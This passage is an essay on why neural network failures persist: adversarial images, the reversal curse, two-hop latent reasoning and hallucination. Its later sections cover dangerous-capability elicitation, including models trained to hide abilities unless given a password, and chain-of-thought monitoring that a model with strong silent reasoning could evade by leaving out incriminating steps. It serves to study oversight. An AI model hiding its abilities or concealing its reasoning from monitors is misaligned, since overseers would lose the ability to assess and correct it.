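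Meyerson's system is a harder case. GPT-4.1 mini chose every one of the million moves, and voting can't help a model that is usually wrong, so the model must have been competent at single moves. But people wrote the strategy, and ordinary code kept track of the disks and counted the votes. The model couldn't have done the whole task alone. If a later model wrote its own strategy, kept its own record of the position and decided when to check a move, we would have good reason to say it could solve the puzzle, even if it used the same method.

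## Failures that have lasted, and why

Some failures have persisted through several generations of networks, despite large increases in data and computation. Image classifiers have misread slightly altered pictures since at least 2013, and language models still state falsehoods with confidence. The architecture may be the cause, but most developers have also kept similar training objectives and ways of grading. Some failures may have lasted because few people had a reason to fix them.

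### Slightly altered images

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too small for people to see could make an image classifier mislabel it. After one such change, the network labeled a school bus an ostrich. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, including some with different numbers of layers or different training images, so the cause wasn't specific to one training run.

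In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that do predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they chose one of ten categories at random for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly so that a network put it in that category, and relabeled it to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures, most of whose labels would look wrong to a person, and tested it on ordinary photographs. It got 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The new network had learned something about real cats from pictures that mostly didn't look like cats, which suggests that the alterations contained patterns that real cats share.

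A few of the random labels may have been right by chance. In a stricter version, the researchers labeled each picture with the category after its true one on the list, so its visible content always pointed to the wrong label. The new network still got 44% of ordinary photographs right.

If Ilyas and colleagues are correct, these errors follow from what training rewards. The penalty depends only on whether the network gives the right label, so a fragile pattern earns as much credit as the shape of an ear. The main fix changes the penalty. Ordinary training minimizes the average of L(x), the penalty on picture x. Adversarial training instead minimizes the average of

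the largest value of L(x + δ), over all allowed changes δ

At each step, an algorithm looks for the small change that hurts the network most, and the network then learns from the changed picture.

This has helped a good deal but hasn't solved the problem. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, researchers often let an attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. An ordinary network gets almost nothing right under a strong attack. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on attacked pictures and about 94% on unaltered ones. People scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some no longer looked like their original category, so the network's 74% should be compared with 90%. Bartoldson's team estimated that closing the rest of the gap just by scaling up the same methods would be impractical.

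Many other proposed fixes failed once someone tried hard to break them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defenses and found that seven mainly made good attacks harder to compute, without making the network much more robust. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Language models have a similar problem with text written to make them ignore their rules. In October 2025 a team including Carlini tested 12 defenses against such text and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

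The training objective is the best-supported cause, but changing it hasn't been enough. Learning robust patterns seems to take much more data, and a good part of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from adding millions of generated images. Architecture may still contribute. People resist these alterations better than networks do, at least when they have time to look, and human brains differ from networks in design as well as experience.

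### Facts learned in one direction

The "reversal curse" has a simpler explanation. GPT-4 showed it when it could name celebrities' parents far more often than it could name the parents' famous children. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who described the curse in 2023, invented facts that no model could have met before, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each. When the training text gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description about 97% of the time. When the text gave the name first, the model almost never could, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

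Suppose A is the name and B is the description. Text that gives A before B has the penalty

−log P(A) − log P(B | A)

so training raises the probability of the description given the name. The reverse question requires P(A | B), which doesn't appear in the penalty. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

A system with consistent probabilities would therefore learn the reverse fact along with the original. But a language model computes each probability by running different text through its layers, and nothing in training makes the results agree. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the weight changes add information about the composition to the network's representation of Hawthorne, but nothing about Hawthorne to its representation of the composition.

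The problem mostly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If the prompt contains the sentence about Hawthorne, followed by a question about who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, attention can find the earlier mention of the title and retrieve the name beside it. The model can use the sentence in either direction because the sentence is still in its input, whereas after training only the changes the sentence made to the weights remain.

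Changing the training data can fix this without changing the architecture. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The models did far better on reversed questions. Models can also reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so in 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from its training documents, including the reversals. Adding this text to the fine-tuning data also helped.

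Other researchers changed the order in which models predict text. LLaDA, a 2025 language model with 8 billion weights, learns to fill in randomly hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. When tested on Chinese poems, it gave the previous line almost as well as the next line, while GPT-4o did much worse at giving the previous line. LLaDA is also a transformer, though each of its positions can draw on later ones as well as earlier ones. Ouail Kitouni and colleagues found in 2024 that letting a model see text on both sides didn't fix the problem by itself, but that training it to predict text in many different orders helped.

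The reversal curse is therefore a fixable gap, caused by training with next-token prediction on facts that appear in only one order. It has probably lasted because the fix isn't worth the extra training for most developers. Adding reversed text to the training data roughly doubles the text to process, while well-known facts already appear in both orders and a model with a search engine can look up the rest.

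### Two facts in a single step

A model may correctly name Bob as Ann's closest friend and give 1987 as Bob's birth year, but still answer wrongly when asked what year Ann's closest friend was born. The question is easy if the model can write "Bob" first, so the test is whether it can combine the two facts without writing the intermediate step, which is called latent reasoning. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 often couldn't, and that larger versions were no better at combining facts they could recall separately.

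Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models could combine two facts, using 64 models trained from scratch with between 1.3 and 8 billion weights. The facts were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them from training. Three sentences each gave a person's birth year, three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the model had to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Almost every model scored within 5 percentage points of that, though all of them could repeat a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

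The exceptions were the transformers with 8 billion weights, which had trained on a trillion tokens and scored about 50%. A model that could solve a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest would get the same score (0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5). Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

Although each of the largest runs cost about $100,000, none was an attempt to teach the skill. The models learned from filtered web text, which may seldom require a reader to combine two facts without writing down the first. In related experiments, a transformer with fewer than 100 million weights quickly became almost perfect at multi-hop retrieval when trained on artificial data designed to teach it. Allen-Zhu concludes that whether a network can learn a skill in training matters far more than whether it could represent that skill in principle, and that developers should include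 simple reasoning examples early in pretraining.

Models have further difficulty when they must recall the facts from training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two facts learned from separate documents, but they could when both facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or when they had learned one of them in pretraining. The kind of fact also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, leaving out any whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine about 80% of the facts when the unstated middle step was a country, but only about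 5% when it was a year. A shortage of layers can't easily explain this difference, since both kinds of question have two hops.

### Layers or exposure?

Two studies from 2026 offer different explanations. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and on questions that combined some of them. The model learned to answer new questions if their second fact had also been the second step of some training question. If it had seen the second fact only by itself, it failed, however long training continued.

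They traced this to a mismatch between layers. When the model learns Bob's birth year, 1987, as an isolated fact, the lower layers find the year and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. When the question is about the birth year of Ann's friend, the lower layers find Bob, and the upper layers then have to look up his birth year, which they never learned to do. The model has both facts but can't retrieve the second one that late in its computation.

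Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with two fixes. First, they gave the upper layers extra training on the single facts, presented in the form that the lower layers produce. This greatly improved the model's performance on the failing cases without changing the architecture, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions. Second, they made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the model ran the same layers twice and could look up the same facts on both passes. This version did well on every kind of question without the extra training.

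In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) instead blame the pretraining data. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on their biographies. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Making the models six times larger didn't help.

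The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions that hadn't appeared in fine-tuning rose to as much as 76% for those people, but stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else under all nine versions of the added text. Text that named the middle person ("Ann's friend Bob was born in 1987") didn't help by itself, perhaps because the model never had to work out who the friend was. Accuracy on three-hop questions didn't improve, even for people whose facts had appeared in two-hop text.

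Karmim and colleagues conclude that such exposure is necessary. That seems right for ordinary transformers with ordinary training on these artificial facts, but too strong as a general claim. Zhang's team got around the problem with extra training on single facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also found that ordinary transformers struggled to combine facts in new ways, while transformers that run the same layers repeatedly could. Running the layers more times let them answer questions with more hops than any in training, but too many repetitions made the answers worse.

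The two explanations are compatible. Exposure to a fact in two-hop questions would teach the upper layers to use it, and repeated layers would make that exposure unnecessary. But it is less clear that large models work like these small ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions about real facts. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, they could read the final answer from its internal state at about layer 4 on average, but the first intermediate answer only at about layer 6. This order is hard to explain if the model takes the hops one at a time. They think the early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick one out, so a failure can come from weak recall or a wrong choice. They didn't see the reversed order on two-hop questions, so the layer explanation may still hold there.

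### What frontier models can do

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports much better results from large commercial models. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The test avoided pairs of facts likely to appear together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
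| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini got their scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question, which gave them no extra information. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The weights were the same either way, so some of the failures came from too little computation, not from missing knowledge. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. The test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning was hidden. When the prompt contained the facts and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly.

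In January 2023, Leo Gao proposed a test of whether models in 2026 would still struggle to combine facts. One question was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts.

GPT-6 Astra followed longer chains of facts in September 2026, when Rohan Subramani gave it 24 prompts and told it to answer immediately. One question led from Belgrade through its airport and an inventor's surname to a chemical element. Astra answered correctly every time, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as a capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol zero. When a description starting from Einstein's birthplace replaced "the Danube", Astra fell to 20%. Subramani estimates the limit at four or five hops for Astra and two or three for Sol, but calls the study unsystematic.

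Part of this gain may come from a change in architecture. News reports said Astra runs some of its layers more than once, as the successful small models did. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thought this highly likely but noted on September 9 that OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. He also thought better training recipes and data were probably the main reasons for Astra's success. Even if the reports are right, models were already improving before Astra. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested how well 14 models released between 2019 and 2026 could answer questions without writing out their reasoning. They measured the length of a question by how long people take to answer it. The length that leading models could manage half the time had doubled about once a year, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5.

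Transformers can do two-hop reasoning but learn it slowly from ordinary text, so it is best described as a learning barrier. A design that reuses its layers seems to learn it more easily. Each additional hop is still harder than the last, so any current model will fail a test with enough hops.

### Confident falsehoods

Researchers recognized hallucination as a problem well before ChatGPT. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues found that more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries they examined contained material that the original articles didn't support.

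In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues explained hallucination in two stages. The first is pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai's team proved that a model's rate of false statements is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is true. For facts without a pattern, they also estimated the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share is a good estimate of how much a sample has missed, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species once each has probably missed many others.

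The second stage explains why post-training hasn't removed the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With confidence p, the expected score from answering is then

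p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6.

OpenAI published an example of how the usual scoring by accuracy can mislead. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many errors. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading, but it shows that a model can make far fewer false claims without answering more questions correctly.

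Progress has been uneven. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and only three of the first models it tried scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead by answering more questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

Other researchers argue that hallucination can't be avoided at all. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli offered a proof based on a method from the theory of computation. They list every possible language model, give each its own question, and define the correct answer to that question as something other than what the model says. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, and in a longer version of the argument, each is wrong about infinitely many.

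This proof is valid but has little to do with transformers, because it applies equally to any computer program. It also counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, even "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer a fixed list of stored questions and decline all others. Such a system would be nearly useless, but it shows that a program can avoid making things up without knowing everything. The proof rules out only a program that knows everything.

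An earlier theorem, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, is more relevant. They proved that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate. A model is calibrated if, roughly, the things it says with a given probability are true about that often. The theorem applies to pretrained models because pretraining rewards calibration, but a developer can give up calibration in post-training by teaching the model to decline whenever it is unsure.

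To decline questions at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of uncertainty. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 had one, since its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training made the match worse. So the best-supported explanation for persistent hallucination is what developers reward, combined with a shortage of information about rare facts. Better grading can train a model to say when it doesn't know those facts, although it can't supply them.

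### How much persistence proves

The number of years a failure has lasted matters less than how many good attempts people have made to fix it. Suppose that a serious attempt would succeed with probability q if the failure were fixable, and that n independent attempts have all failed. The odds in favor of a real limit then go up by a factor of

1 / (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fixable gap has a 20% chance of being fixed on each attempt, ten failed attempts multiply the odds that the failure is an architectural limit by about 9. If nobody has tried to fix it, the odds stay the same, however long the failure has lasted.

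By this measure, the reversal curse is no evidence of an architectural limit, since changing the data largely fixed it. Failures on two-hop questions are weak evidence, because small transformers learned to answer such questions after suitable training and large ones have steadily improved. Hallucination is also weak evidence as long as the most widely used tests reward guessing.

The strongest evidence for an architectural limit is that networks still do worse than people on slightly altered images, though many capable people have tried to fix the problem for more than a decade. But most of the successful attempts used some form of adversarial training, so their shared shortcomings may come from that method. The networks included convolutional networks and transformers, so if there is a limit, it probably isn't specific to either design. If a team reached 90% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10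 images with an existing architecture, that would show that the architecture doesn't rule out that level of accuracy. If a new architecture reached 90% with the same data and training while the old ones stayed near 74%, that would be good evidence that the old designs had been part of the problem.

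## What each diagnosis predicts about future systems

Each diagnosis of a network's failure implies that some changes will fix it and others won't, so we can make predictions before anyone builds the next system. If a prediction turns out to be wrong, we should reconsider the diagnosis, as a doctor should when antibiotics don't clear up an infection she thought was bacterial.

In the table, "more data" means more examples of the task with correct answers, and "a larger model" means one with the same architecture trained on the same kind of text.

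| Diagnosis | Better prompt | More computation per answer | More data | Larger model | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | Fixes it, if the prompt removes the obstacle | Little change | Little change | Often helps, because stronger models cope better with awkward tests | Little change |
| Too little computation | Helps only by getting the model to write out steps | Fixes it | Some help | Some help, from extra layers | Helps if it allows more steps per token |
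| Missing data | Helps only if it supplies what is missing | Little change | Fixes it | Helps if examples are rare, but not if there are none | Little change |
| Misdirected objective | Some help | Some help, but the bias returns on harder tasks | Fixes it only if the shortcut fails on the new examples | Little change | Hard to predict |
| Learning barrier | Little change, unless it splits the task into easier steps | Helps if writing out steps avoids the barrier | Little change from answers alone, but worked steps can fix it | Hard to predict | Can make the task easy to learn |
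| Architectural limit | No change | No change | No change | Moves the limit at most | Can remove it |

The last row applies only if the conditions of use stay the same, so a model's success when it writes out its steps doesn't refute a limit on what it can do in a single forward pass.

A new release usually changes the size, the data and the post-training at once, so an improvement is consistent with almost every diagnosis. Testing a change that should work under one diagnosis but not another is more informative. If training on thousands of extra answers doesn't help but training on a few hundred worked solutions does, a learning barrier is more likely than missing data. Predicting the size of the improvement also helps, since "some help" could mean one percentage point or fifty.

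### Long chains of facts

GPT-6 Astra still fails at some of Subramani's questions, which require it to combine many facts without writing anything down.

The test could be at fault. For instance, four capitals lie on the Danube, so a clue about a capital on that river may require Astra to choose between them as well as recall an extra fact. We could check this by letting Astra write out its steps. If it still failed, the question might be unclear or Astra might not know one of the facts. If it succeeded, the problem would be combining the facts without writing out the steps. Too little computation is probably part of that problem, since even adding meaningless numbers after the question helped Gemini 3 Pro.

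Pretraining rewards predicting text, and doing that well may require some silent reasoning, so the training objective may not be to blame for models' weakness in this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity in the pretrained model, and some changes to the architecture, improved reasoning without written steps. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better silent reasoning. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and differ in other ways, so a correlation between models can't establish the cause.

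Silent reasoning has improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, rated math problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without written steps, Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for models tested earlier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That is about 2.7 doublings (log₂(40/6)). Ward and colleagues, using a different test, had found a rate of about one doubling a year, at which this improvement would have taken nearly three years.

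The failures seem best explained by a learning barrier that gets lower as pretraining improves, combined with too little computation in one pass. If so, a model with the same architecture and lower perplexity should handle longer chains, and running its layers more times should extend them further. With either change, the model should still fail once the chain is long enough. If perplexity fell substantially and the chains got no longer, the architecture would become the more likely cause.

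### Two costly errors

People who mistake a gap for a limit are likely to be surprised by the next model, as the reader who bet against Alexander on image generators was. A bank might identify customers by voice because current programs can't imitate a particular person convincingly. If this inability is only a gap, someone may close it before the bank has another way to check who is calling.

The opposite error is to mistake a limit for a gap and rely on a fix that doesn't come. For example, a hospital might buy a program that reads scans well but sometimes fails on slightly altered images, and expect an update to solve this, even though the problem has remained unsolved since 2014.

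The bank and the hospital don't need to be certain of the diagnosis. Let p be the probability that the failure goes away while it still matters to them. The bank should prepare if

p × (loss if unprepared) > (cost of preparing)

If a second identity check costs $1 million and a wave of fraud would cost $50 million, the bank should add the check whenever p is above 2%. The hospital should rely on a fix only if

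p × (gain if the fix comes) > (1 − p) × (loss if it doesn't)

If the loss would be four times the gain, p has to be above 80%. So if p is 50% in both cases, the bank should act as though the failure will go away, and the hospital should act as though it won't.

Some theories of transformers have a good record of predicting failures, but that isn't enough for planning, because one wrong prediction can do more harm than many right ones prevent.

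### When a model fails a safety test

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they want the model to fail. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that someone who excuses an ordinary failure needs a good explanation for it other than a lack of ability. But in a safety test, the developer should have to rule out such explanations, because a hidden ability could do a lot of harm.

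How reassuring a failure is depends on how thorough the elicitation was. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test would reveal the ability, if it exists, with probability s. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

0.3 × (1 − s) / (0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7)

If s is 0.5, this is about 18%. If s is 0.95, it is about 2%.

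To estimate s, researchers can hide an ability in a model and see whether testers' methods find it. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide what they could do unless the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts brought out the hidden ability, but steering the model's internal state did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the models that hid their ability most robustly, so a tester who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't program. However, a deliberately hidden ability may be harder to bring out than one that a model merely fails to use.

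Ordinary tests can also greatly underestimate a model's abilities. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that this is why METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities without details of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

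Official guidance in Europe now addresses this problem directly. Companies can follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, and those that don't must show it some other way. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that Appendix 3.2 requires companies that sign to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must also match what likely misusers could do and how people will use the model. It can include fine-tuning, tools and more computation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026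 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules.

The rule about misusers is sensible but hard to apply. AISI points out that misusers vary widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Even the number of attempts matters, since a patient criminal can make far more than a tester does.

"State of the art" also changes after the test. If a company releases a model in March and someone invents a better harness in June, the weights are the same but the system can do more. In a framework document based on the code, METR (2025) therefore asks for safety margins as well as state-of-the-art elicitation. If better elicitation typically adds 20 percentage points within a year, a model that scores 15 points below a danger threshold today shouldn't count as safely below it.

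### Safety arguments that rest on a limit

Some safety arguments rely on a model's weakness even when no test is involved. An important one concerns latent reasoning:

- A complicated harmful plan requires a lot of reasoning.
- The model can't do that much reasoning without writing it down.
- A monitor, which is usually another model, can read what it writes and raise an alarm.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls models' written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but warns that this opportunity may be fragile and that monitoring will miss some misbehavior. It advises developers to consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor this reasoning.

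The argument also depends on models being bad at controlling what their reasoning shows, since a model that controlled it well could leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI reported this weakness in reasoning models in March 2026, in a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

Both weaknesses can go away, and whether they will depends on the diagnosis. Silent reasoning has an architectural limit because the number of layers is fixed, but the safety argument holds only if that limit is well below what a harmful plan requires. Suppose a plan takes an hour of thought. That is 10 times what AISI's earlier models could do silently, but only 1.5 times what Astra could. These ratios are only illustrative, since minutes of competition math may not translate into minutes of scheming, but the margin has clearly shrunk.

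The limit also depends on what developers build. Safety researchers said in September that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. In November OpenAI concluded from its own experiments that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. AISI likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026; Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

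Monitoring is still useful, since a monitor that catches many harmful plans is much better than none. But a developer who relies on a weakness should measure it in every new model, and again after any change that, going by the table, could remove it. For latent reasoning, those changes include better pretraining and running layers more than once, and developers have good commercial reasons to pursue both.

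### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Ideally, researchers could predict that a weakness will disappear before training the model that lacks it. They can predict fairly well how pretraining loss falls as they add computation, but scores on particular tasks are much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, or stayed flat before jumping. The trend for the same task could also differ between experiments. Scores on one test of common sense rose and then fell in one study but improved steadily in another that offered more answer choices, among other differences.

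Abilities are hardest to forecast when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. These cases are also the most worrying for safety. One option is to look for very rare successes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PassUntil, a 2023 method that can detect tiny improvements by sampling each problem until the model succeeds. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries needs about 10,000 tries per problem, which takes a lot of computation.

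Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a cheaper approach. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models start to improve on it, and more examples shift the starting point to weaker models still. They fitted this shift with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining penalty at which scores start to rise above chance, and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

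The forecasts were made from saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights, from different points in its training, and checked against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true penalty. The method could forecast results at up to 4.3 times the training computation on a broad multiple-choice exam and 3.9 times on grade-school math, but only 2.3 times on grammar and 1.9 times on common sense. If developers quadrupled their computation every year, even the longest of these forecasts would give only about a year's warning.

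An error of 0.1 in the penalty can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues forecast that LLaMA 2, whose largest version had 70 billion weights, would start to improve on a hard programming test at about 325 billion. The penalty drops by only about 0.15 between those sizes, so an error of 0.1 could put the forecast size wrong by a factor of two or three. They couldn't check the forecast because there was no larger LLaMA 2 to test. They also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or speeds up its development, though the forecast depends only on the trend continuing.

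van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, applied a similar idea with hints instead of fine-tuning. They showed models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, they modeled accuracy as

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the training computation (or of the model's size), H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Help can therefore stand in for scale. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, showing a model a third of the solution would help as much as training it with ten times the computation. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without hints.

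This reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the best case, a forecast from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations came within 3 points of the math score of a model trained with 10²³, which was 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. This method forecasts much further ahead than that of Snell and colleagues, but it required a stronger model that had seen the solutions, and several training runs at most sizes. With only the original run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Testers would also need worked solutions to dangerous tasks, which they may not have or may not want to write down.

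The main comparisons left out cases where every model in a family scored zero without hints. That is reasonable for comparing forecasts, but the 4.3 points therefore don't measure how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. To separate gaps from limits, researchers would have to test the method on tasks known to be beyond an architecture, such as following long chains of facts in a single pass.

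Other methods make narrower predictions. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses records of successful work by trained programming agents to judge which base models are worth training further. Its rankings of ten base models closely matched their performance after training, but a ranking doesn't show when a model will gain an ability. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast scores on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

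Most of these forecasts assume that the next model will resemble the previous ones. Snell and colleagues tested only transformers and warn that their results may not carry over to other architectures, or even to models that learn by distillation. Hu and colleagues report that their network also works on architectures it wasn't trained on, but they trained it on openly available models, not on the leading companies' unreleased ones. If the reports about Astra's repeated layers are right, a good test would have been to use these methods to forecast its silent reasoning before OpenAI trained it.
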